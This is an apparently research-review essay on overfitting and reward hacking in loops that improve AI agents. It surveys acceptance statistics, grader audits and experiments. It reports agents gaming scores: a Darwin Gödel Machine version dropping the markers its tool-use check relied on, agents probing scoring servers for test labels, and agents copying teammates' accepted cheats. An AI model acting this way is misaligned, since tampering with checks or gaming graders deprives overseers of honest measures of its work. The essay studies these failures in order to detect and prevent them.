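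However, the theorem, taken literally, requires about 14 million held-out tasks to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these constants for practical use. Their simulation used less noise and a threshold of 4 points, and 10,000 held-out examples were enough to prevent overfitting.

A typical agent loop has far fewer than that. With 40 search tasks and 40 held-out tasks, and a 50% chance of success on each, the two scores differ by more than 4 points about three-quarters of the time by luck alone. A budget of ten would run out after about 14 candidates. A threshold wide enough to avoid this, perhaps 20 points, would leave most overfitting undetected.

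### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where only the best score matters. The algorithm stores the best score released so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a margin η, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.05 allows only about 20 improvements, however many submissions there are. There are therefore few possible histories, as when a loop rarely accepts a change.

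With the Ladder, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items. If the organiser publishes exact scores instead, the attack above can produce an error of the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. But the Ladder's guarantee is too loose to be useful for small benchmarks. With 89 tasks and 20 submissions, the bound is about 70 percentage points even with the best choice of margin, while guessing 50% for every agent would never be wrong by more than 50 points.

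A second version of the Ladder needs no preset margin. It releases a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the task-by-task difference. If two agents get different results on 20% of 89 tasks, the new one must solve at least five more tasks than the other. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic because it doesn't correct for reuse or for the number of tests. This version still withstood their attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder did no harm there, but there was little overfitting for it to prevent.

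To use either algorithm, a loop would have to hide the held-out scores and logs from the proposer and give it separate search tasks to learn from. Meta-Harness would need this change because its proposer reads every log from the tasks it is scored on. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The same result would apply to parallel proposers that share what they learn but each have their own Ladder, so they should share one Ladder.

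### Making later acceptances harder

Sun and colleagues build the counting argument into an acceptance rule called REUSE. The proposer learns only which candidate won, if any, and each comparison uses McNemar's test. With K candidates per round and a total permitted error of α, a comparison in round t, after p acceptances, may use an error of

δ = α / (t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)).

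C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. With probability at least 1 − α, every change that REUSE accepts in the run is a real improvement. Half of each δ can go to the test and half to a lower bound on the total gain. With this split, one candidate per round and α = 5%, a change needs eight wins and no losses to be accepted in the first round. In round 20, it needs 16 wins and no losses if the loop has accepted nothing yet, and 26 if it has accepted two changes. On 89 tasks, 26 wins and no losses is a gain of 29 percentage points.

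Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a problem with far more data. A small Qwen model changed a program that predicts forest types, with up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds. The table shows averages over 30 runs that reused 2,000 held-out examples.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True gain (points) | Overstatement of the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
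| Highest score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| McNemar at 5% for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| McNemar, error split evenly over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.05 |

REUSE matched the gain of the ordinary rule without its false acceptances. The even split also made no false acceptances, even though it ignores the dependence created by reuse, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction for reuse was necessary. REUSE probably did better than the even split because it allows more error in the early rounds, when large improvements are available. Even the ordinary rule overstated its final gain by less than half a point after as many as 1,600 candidates.

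### Test sets that survived heavy use

Reusing test sets seems to have caused less overfitting than textbook advice would suggest. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, says that a test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but thousands of papers have reused the same few image collections. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two 2019 studies that looked for overfitting from test set reuse. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old images largely carried over, so overfitting to the old test sets was probably not the main cause of the fall. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and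 found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and only some of them apply to agents. One is that machine learning test sets are large, typically with at least 10,000 items according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), but agent benchmarks often have fewer than 100. Another is that problems with many possible classes are harder to overfit, but most agent tasks have only two outcomes, pass and fail. A third is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less room for lucky differences. This may apply to agents, because a loop's candidates are similar edits of one artifact.

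Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful strategies are short. A Claude agent searched for good ways to train models on eight datasets and received a validation score after each attempt. Another language model compressed each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens, and a new agent tried to reproduce the result from that note, without the validation data. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or did better, in 38 of 41 cases. A note this short can hold little information about the quirks of the validation set. In a second experiment, the searching agent was told only whether each model was the best so far. It did as well as with exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

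To check that the method could detect overfitting, they gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Attempts to reproduce the result from a 128-token note failed in all 38, but in only six of the other 64.

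This is the closest evidence about language models as searchers, and it is encouraging, but every validation set had at least 5,000 items. With up to 50 attempts and seven improvements, the one-bit method guarantees an error of at most 4.7 points on 5,000 items, but on 89 items the limit rises to 35 points. Agent artifacts are also longer than 32 tokens. A 2,000-token skill can hold many task-specific details, and a short note could omit useful knowledge, such as a bank's procedures, along with the overfitted details.

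### Small sets searched by language models

Hu and Tang measured the effect of reuse directly on small sets, in the loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. They tracked how much each loop's lead over its accuracy on separate questions had grown since the start. The table compares this inflation after 11 to 20 rounds with the worst case after 20 rounds if the proposer learns only which of four rewrites won, if any.

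| Reused selection items | Measured inflation (points) | Worst-case bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 | over 100 |
| 64 | 7.2 | 53 |
| 256 | 1.7 | 26 |

The comparison is rough because the measured values are averages while the bound holds for 95% of runs, but the worst-case bound is clearly far too pessimistic for these loops. Even so, 7 points of inflation with 64 items is larger than most of the gains reported in papers on agent improvement. Selecting candidates that scored well by luck could produce much of this inflation even if the rounds were independent.

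Hyperparameter search, in which a program tunes the settings of a learning algorithm, also reuses one validation set many times. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of runs. In the rest, the paper describes the harm as usually mild, but occasionally bad enough that the search chose settings worse than the defaults.

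These results suggest that reusing a test set does little damage when it has several thousand items and the feedback is narrow. With a few dozen items, a loop's own score can't serve as evidence of its progress. The effect of reuse on long agent tasks remains largely untested, because nobody has run a search against a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench for hundreds of rounds and then compared the resulting score with the score on a large set of new tasks of the same kind.

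### Fresh tasks, rotating tasks and a final test

Drawing new tasks for every decision removes the dependence. ZayxShawn objects that this requires a steady supply of new tasks with known answers, which an agent rarely has. Even with such a supply, reusing tasks can give a smaller error bound. Twenty rounds with 89 fresh tasks each take 1,780 tasks, and the error bound for any one decision is 14 points. If the loop instead reuses all 1,780 tasks in every round and reveals only its decisions, the bound after 20 decisions is 7 points. But reuse takes 35,600 task runs per side of the comparison instead of 1,780. Fresh tasks are therefore better when runs are expensive and tasks are plentiful, and a large reused set is better when tasks are scarce.

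Rotation is a compromise in which each round draws a random sample from a larger pool. If the loop also reruns the incumbent on each new sample, a version that was lucky on one sample has to score well again on the next. This protection weakens as the loop uses more of the pool. If each round draws 40 tasks from a pool of 200, the loop has used about two-thirds of the pool after five rounds and nearly 90% after ten.

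Gao and colleagues' TRUST draws its tasks this way and corrects for the overlap. It raises the standard a candidate must meet by β times the probability that the next task has been used before. Its guarantee holds only if reuse inflates results by no more than β, and the user must choose β without knowing the true inflation. Hu and Tang found no benefit from rotation, but their trial covered only three runs, so whether it improves the final agent remains open.

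A final test that the loop never uses gives an unbiased estimate of the total gain, though it can't prevent false acceptances during the search. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removes the average bias, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. Smaller tests give very little information. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that raised the success rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones, and says the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain is a net of two cases, which an unchanged agent could easily show on a second run.

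A final test also stops being final if developers change the loop because of its result, such as a disappointing score, and then rerun the test. They have then started to select on the test, and its next score needs the same caution as a score from any other reused test.

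## How loops and agents exploit the scoring rule

New tasks can expose overfitting, but they usually can't expose an agent that exploits the grader, because they come with the same grader. Take again the agent that does the accounts of a small firm. Its score could rise without any improvement in its accounts if it exploited one of the following:

- **A quirk of the grader.** The grader marks "1,200" as wrong because the answer key has "1200". A skill that tells the agent to leave out commas raises the score.
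- **A measure that stands in poorly for the goal.** The grader works as designed, but it checks only that the books balance. Entering every difference under "miscellaneous" raises the score.
- **The measuring process.** The agent can open the file with the expected totals, or change the program that compares them.

Researchers classify these exploits differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses two classes, a flawed reward signal and an environment with too few constraints, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with tools, uses six, including one for attempts to crash the grader or make it time out. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against combining different mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking. That seems right, because a misplaced comma and a rewritten test need different fixes.

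### Large gains that came from the grader

Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains reported for improvement loops, on twelve benchmarks with three models. They first tested whether a single instruction could account for each gain. For each benchmark, a language model flagged instructions that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote the most likely one as a rule, and added only that rule to the starting agent. They did not revise it after seeing the results. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

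The audit found a flaw in the evaluation on eight of the twelve benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues repaired these flaws by restoring the official evaluation, having two language models judge answers by meaning, or leaving out the faulty questions. The median gain on these benchmarks then fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows the gains in points for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on seven of the eight.

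| Benchmark | Flaw | Loop's gain | Gain from one rule | Loop's gain after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | Every formula counts as an empty cell | 38.4 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Only a bare integer counts | 39.5 | 57.8 | 2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (multiple-choice questions on theorems) | One option is correct whenever it appears | 36.8 | 9.7 | −1.2 |
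| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | The instruction to answer with a bare value is missing | 21.1 | 21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA (questions about document images) | Answers must match almost letter for letter | 14.1 | 15.5 | −0.7 |
| SearchQA (trivia with search results) | Answers must match exactly | 9.1 | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | Answers must match exactly | 6.7 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

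For example, suppose a SpreadsheetBench task asks for the total of a column, and the agent's program writes the formula =SUM(B2:B19) in the answer cell. Anyone opening the file in Excel would see the right total. But the grader released with the improvement method read the file without recalculating it, so it treated the cell as empty. If the agent instead calculated the total in Python and wrote the number in the cell, it passed. The rule required the agent to do this every time and never write a formula.

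With this rule alone, Luna's score rose from 35.3% to 75.2%, slightly above the 73.7% it reached with the full evolved artifacts. But when Zeng and colleagues had each file recalculated with LibreOffice, a free spreadsheet program, as the official evaluation does, the starting agent scored 69.4%. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from correct formulas that the starting agent had already written and the grader had marked as wrong. Typing numbers instead of formulas also makes the agent less useful to most people, because a typed number doesn't update when the figures in the column change.

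Even the 5.9 points that remained after the repair may not reflect better spreadsheet work. When Zeng and colleagues reran the loops with the repaired grader, the artifacts that kept a gain did so by writing numbers and avoiding functions LibreOffice doesn't support.

A single sentence did not always reproduce the gain. In LiveMathematicianBench, 85 of the 177 questions include an option stating that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and this option is the right answer in all 85. With a one-sentence instruction to prefer it, Luna chose it on only 27% of the questions where it was correct, compared with 92% with the evolved skill. The skill gave a reason for the choice, made the option the default, listed the wordings in which it appears, and repeated the instruction just before the final answer. So the loop had also optimized the wording that gets the model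 to take the shortcut. On the 60 test questions without this option, no artifact improved the score.

Other gains were real. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts kept a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair because they helped the agent find more of the articles it needed. The audit found no flaw in HoVer, where the agent has to find the articles relevant to a claim. Better search strategies produced gains of 8 to 13 points there. With two of the three models, one sentence recovered only about 40% of those gains.

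A gain that a one-sentence instruction can reproduce may still be real. In the PUPA benchmark, an agent may ask an outside model for help but should not pass on the user's private details. A one-sentence instruction to replace those details with general descriptions recovered essentially the whole gain of 10 to 18 points. That gain is real because the benchmark is meant to measure how well the agent protects those details. Nine of the 27 combinations behind the 90% figure come from PUPA, HoVer and ALFWorld, where the audit found no flaw. The one-sentence test therefore shows only that a gain is simple, and the evidence that most of the large gains were spurious comes from the repaired graders.

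### Why a loop finds the shortcut first

An improvement loop can exploit a flaw in the scoring rule without searching for one. The proposer reads logs of passed and failed attempts and suggests changes based on whatever seems to separate them. A rule that suits the grader can raise scores on most spreadsheet tasks at once, while a real improvement, such as a better way to handle dates, helps with a few.

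The loop then accepts the rule because the gain is so large. The validation set for SpreadsheetBench had 39 tasks, so the 30-point gain from writing numbers meant passing about 12 more tasks. Even if each version is evaluated only once, a candidate that is truly 30 points better will outscore the incumbent more than 99% of the time, compared with about 60% for the 3-point improvement in the earlier 40-task example.

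Zeng and colleagues observed the same rule under two graders that rewarded it by different amounts. Under the flawed grader, SkillOpt-Lite discovered the rule in all eight runs with the smallest model. Under the repaired grader, writing numbers was still worth about 6 points because LibreOffice can't evaluate some formulas, but that is only two or three validation tasks. Half of the 12 artifacts that the loops produced under the repaired grader stated the rule, and only two of the 12 made the agent follow it.

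Statistical acceptance tests do not protect against shortcuts that exploit the scoring rule. A shortcut that produced twelve wins and no losses would pass McNemar's test, PACE, and even a test whose error budget is divided over 200 candidates. These tests also reject most small real gains, so shortcuts could make up a larger share of the changes they accept.

Selection doesn't always favour cheating, though. Srikanth and colleagues found that reward hacking on one kind of task fell from 55% to 32% across the successive agents their loop selected.

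### Measures that stand in poorly for the goal

A grader can work as designed and still reward the wrong thing. The repaired SpreadsheetBench grader compares values, but 151 of the 281 test tasks require a formula, so an agent can pass those tasks by typing in the finished number. With two of the models, the improvement method AHE gained 11 to 13 points on the formula tasks and only 3 to 4 points on the others.

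SearchQA, a more extreme case, is meant to test whether a model can answer questions from search results. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the search results and judged answers by meaning, one model's score fell from 84.2% to 81.9%, and the scores of the other two rose by about a point. A loop could do well on this benchmark without making the agent better at using search results.

People sometimes choose an imperfect measure because the real goal provides too little feedback to guide a loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed eleven mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that scores each new version.

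The aim of one problem was to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few flat cuts as possible. If only complete solutions count, the score doesn't show when the system is getting closer to one. The user considered partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but pointed out that a 99% solution is very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could still explore incomplete solutions while giving priority to complete ones.

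Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, published in April 2026, had a carefully chosen measure that still left several unintended routes open. The experiment asked how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

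PGR = (accuracy with the method − accuracy of the weak teacher) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the weak teacher).

A method scores 0 if it does no better than the teacher and 1 if it matches the result of training on correct labels. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of preferences between chat answers. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

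PGR measures accuracy, but the purpose was to learn from the weak teacher. On two other datasets, the agents found ways to be accurate without the teacher. For mathematics problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was usually right. For programming problems, they grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also wrote tests and ran the programs, which gave them the answers directly.

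Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, but they predicted none of these shortcuts. A separate test on harder problems or problems from a different source did not expose the dataset patterns either, because the same patterns held there. The researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

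### Interfering with the measurement

The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment also exploited the scoring. They had no access to the test labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some agents trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random seeds, kept the copy with the highest test score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also used the returned scores to work out the labels of individual test examples. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still exploited the scores.

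The headline score of 0.97 is a selected score, because the agents could use the test scores to guide their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. Better evidence comes from applying two of the methods to the mathematics and programming datasets, with their settings retuned but their design unchanged. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. So some of the improvement was real, though it didn't carry over everywhere. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

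In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a modified agent disabled the check on its own behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that their model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up tool use when its input became very long, writing a command and a plausible result as plain text without running anything. In one log, its output showed six tests passing when none had been run. In a side experiment, they ran DGM for 150 rounds to try to fix this.

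Each new agent attempted three tasks from SWE-bench. On each task, it earned up to one point for a log without invented tool use. It could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model, but only if it had achieved the first goal. The final score was the average over the three tasks, out of 2. To detect invented tool use, the harness put special markers around every real tool call. A model that imitated a tool call would reproduce these markers in its own text, so the checking program searched that text for them.

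Version 96 reached 1.67 without gaming the score. The versions leading up to it had improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a supposed tool result when no tool had run. Version 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and recorded tool use in a different format. The model could still invent tool use, but the checking program could no longer recognise it.

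An agent with 2, 2 and 1 points on the three tasks would score 1.67. A loop that kept only the top scorer could therefore have discarded the honest solution because of one point on one task.

The agents could not see the checking program while they modified themselves, but version 114 still got around it. The check depended on markers written by the agent's own code, and the agent could edit that code. Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the check more often when the program was visible, but they don't give rates.

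AlphaEvolve can't modify its evaluation function, but Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure there too. One mathematician reported a program that had defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Other programs got a high score by returning a type of value that the evaluation function wasn't built to handle. Another user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". A model checked the set-up for known loopholes before each experiment and caught common ones, but new ones still emerged during the runs. The study draws on interviews, messages and usage logs, and gives no rate of reward hacking. Its authors all work at Google DeepMind, so they had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their company's system.

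Perfect scores deserve particular suspicion. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for a harness that writes secure code. The search reported 100% on all three measures on 30 tasks where the original harness had a combined score of 46.7%. The paper calls the perfect score an artifact and argues that files which affect scoring need to be protected by something outside the part of the system that the search can edit. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents found stored results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers from them.

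Tampering does more harm in an improvement loop than in a single test, because later versions inherit any tampered component the loop accepts. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore examines changes to the harness code over successive rounds, instead of checking only whether an agent cheats on a given task.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also learn a cheat from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong answer, so a correct program fails it. The instructions told the agents not to write special code for test inputs or change the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test in either of the forbidden ways had therefore broken an explicit rule.

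When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then added a sentence saying the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not get it. Nobody had shown these agents a cheat or suggested one.

In other experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The table shows how the share of agents that cheated varied with the number of accepted cheats in the record.

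| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These figures are a better guide than the paper's headline comparison, in which 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison used teams whose records filled up as they worked, so the agents that saw a cheat may also have had problems on which cheating was easier. In the experiment behind the table, Vaid controlled what each agent saw, and the effect was still large, but much of Luna's cheating occurred without any example.

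Agents still copied cheats that had been rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, a model reviewed each program and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection, also cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations: the label "accepted" works as permission, which a rejection removes, and the program itself still shows how to pass a test that every honest attempt fails.

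Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%, which is modestly reassuring for loops that pass on notes and discard the conversation.

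The results also depend on the problem and the model. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but no agent cheated on another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found the opposite ranking in a different setting, where an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

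Vaid studied teams of agents, not loops that rewrite a prompt or a harness. But many improvement loops show the proposer a record of earlier versions and their scores, and SkillOpt also shows it rejected edits. If cheating spreads the same way in these loops, one accepted shortcut could influence every later proposal, and the proposer could still copy a rejected one left in the record. It is untested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

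### Cheating, accident, or following the format

A version that scores well by suiting its grader may have cheated deliberately, accidentally fitted a quirk in the grader, or adopted a format that the task requires. The score doesn't show which of these happened, so evaluators need other evidence.

The gain on OfficeQA came from legitimate adaptation to the answer format. The official benchmark tells agents to answer with a bare value, but the version released with SkillOpt-Lite left this instruction out. The loop rediscovered it, and Luna's score rose by 21 points. With the official instruction restored, the starting agent scored 61.0% and the evolved one 60.9%, so the gain is no evidence that the loop made the agent better at finding answers in Treasury documents. Evaluators can test for this kind of gain by giving the starting agent the format instruction too and measuring how much of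 the improvement remains.

Writing numbers instead of formulas probably fit the faulty grader by accident. In the logs, formulas would have looked like a method that fails, and a proposer could conclude that without knowing that the grader was at fault. Writing numbers is still a shortcut, whatever the intent, because the advantage almost disappears under a correct grader and someone who asked for a formula doesn't get one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a similar case, in which an edit raised the score only by matching the wording that the judging model preferred, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

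Whether a behavior counts as an exploit can also depend on the purpose of the task. Running a program to see whether it works is good practice in nearly every programming job, but it was an exploit in the weak-to-strong experiment, which aimed to find out how much a model can learn from a weak teacher.

A claim of deliberate cheating needs evidence that the agent knew what it was doing. An explicit prohibition helps, because breaking it is harder to explain as an accident. Vaid's agents and DGM's version 114 were both given one. Version 114's case is still unclear, because a comment in its code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which could be read as ordinary tidying.

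The agent's written reasoning can provide stronger evidence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scores it separately for whether the model assesses the correctness of its own solution, predicts what the grader will accept, and identifies a way to exploit the difference. A model that does all three and then submits a solution that its reasoning identified as wrong is unlikely to have done so by mistake. The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence that a model didn't cheat, since models can cheat without writing down their intent.

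If no honest agent can pass a task, a pass is evidence of gaming, whatever the agent was thinking. The faulty tests in Vaid's experiments work this way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, one benchmark case happened to be impossible, and the developers discovered the copied answers because some runs passed it.

Even with such a test, someone has to read the code. Language models reviewed the programs flagged by Vaid's first automatic detector, without being told which experimental group each came from, and classified only 78% of them as cheating. A program counted as cheating if it named specific test inputs, adjusted a value against the rules, or changed the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest.

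Recording attempts and successes separately also helps. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repair tasks, uses a model to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counts as an attempt, which includes looking for solution files even if this didn't affect the result. A score of 0.85 or more counts as an exploit, such as deliberately making a temporary fix where the task calls for a lasting one. The exploit counts as successful only if the grader also rewarded it. An improvement loop that counts only successful exploits would miss a version that tries to cheat and fails, but whose descendants might succeed.

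## Hidden grading, isolated graders and several benchmarks

An improvement loop can block many exploits by limiting what each of its parts can read and change. The agent that works on the tasks needs some feedback, and the proposer needs to know where earlier versions failed, but neither needs to see the test answers or edit the grader.

### Who can read, who can write and who gets the scores

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tests agents on machine learning tasks where the folder contains a training script, an evaluation script and a reference version of the metric. The agent can edit all three unless a rule blocks it. The benchmark distinguishes evaluator tampering, where the agent changes the evaluation so that the reported score no longer reflects the model's performance, from leakage, where the training code reads the test data. Each requires a separate protection, because an agent can still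 read the test answers when the evaluation script is read-only, and can still make the script print 100% when the answers are hidden.

Even when the test data is hidden and the grader is isolated, an agent can exploit the scores it gets back. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, running the model GLM-5.2, that had trained sound classifiers on three datasets and still had to choose the threshold at which a classifier answers "yes". The agent wrote a program that sent one threshold after another to the grading service and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test. It called the grader 128 times and ended up with extreme thresholds, one of them 0.99992. It never opened the test data or changed the grader, and the benchmark's judge marked the result as valid.

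Hiding the grader's code is also not enough if the agent controls what the grader measures. For example, version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that a hidden check relied on.

### Public scores for the work, private scores for selection

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI described AIDE² in September 2026. It improves the code of a research agent that itself improves other programs, and it uses separate scores for working and for selection.

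1. The research agent receives a program and a metric, such as a model to train and its accuracy. It edits the program repeatedly and sees only a public score.
2. It stops when it has spent a fixed amount of money on model calls and on running its programs, then returns one solution of its choice.
3. The system scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is the average private score over all tasks, with several runs per task.
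4. A second agent, the proposer, reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one.
5. The rewrite becomes the new incumbent if its grade is higher.

An agent that overfits its solutions to the public score gets a poor private grade, so the loop selects against overfitting within a task. The fixed budget stops an agent from raising its grade just by making more attempts. But the private grades are hidden only from the working agent. The proposer reads the exact grade of every earlier version, so over a long run the agent's code can still overfit to the selection tasks, as with any reused test set.

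The main run took eight days. The proposer wrote 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

Accepted rewrites raised the score by about 0.011 on average. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so some of the seven acceptances may have been luck. Good rewrites may also have been rejected by bad luck, since four of the ten rejected ideas that the paper gives as examples missed by no more than 0.007. Lock-in is also possible because the loop grades each version only once.

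About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop that selected on public scores might have accepted them. Some of them may not have been overfitted, because both scores are noisy and a rewrite can do better on one and worse on the other by chance.

### Tests outside the loop

The private grade was also used to select the agents, so Srikanth and colleagues tested three of them and Weco's own agent on four benchmarks not used in the search. The table shows average scores with standard errors, and higher is better on all four benchmarks.

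| Benchmark | Starting agent | Accepted at step 47 | Accepted at step 85 (final) | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest optimisation problems) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
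| WeatherBench 2 (a weather model) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent by more than three standard errors on each of the first three benchmarks, which is good evidence that the loop found real improvements. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent, but it is the only result from a field unlike those of the selection tasks. Both evolved agents found the same kind of solution in every run, while the starting agent found a comparable one at most once.

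The last two accepted changes, at steps 63 and 85, raised the private grade further but clearly helped only on ALE-Bench. The final agent's lead over Weco's own agent is also less impressive than it looks, because it is clear only on ALE-Bench, where Weco's agent did no better than the stripped-down version the search started from.

Part of the gain came from repairing an obvious weakness. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. Five of its FML-Bench runs, and 48 runs in a separate ALE-Bench test with a larger budget, ended early because the prompt became too long for the model. The final agent reads a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were typically between 7 and 50 times shorter. On a fixed budget, shorter prompts can also allow more search steps. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which of the other changes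 matter. One of them, a rule meant to avoid picking a solution with a lucky score, never changed which solution the agent returned.

### How the reward hacking rate fell

The fall in reward hacking from 55% to 32% was measured on another kind of task that the loop had not used. The researchers reused the design of Zhao and colleagues' graphics-processor experiment, in which agents see only a program's speed in isolation. They put the agents' programs, called kernels, into code that trains three kinds of neural network. They compared 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, averaging speeds over three runs. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation and either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup.

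The 55% rate is 21 of the 38 pairs, and the 32% rate is 12. If the pairs are independent, the two rates are about two standard errors apart, but pairs may share a kernel or a training program, so the evidence is probably weaker than that. Weco's own agent had a rate of 39%, or 15 pairs, which is too close to the final agent's rate to distinguish them.

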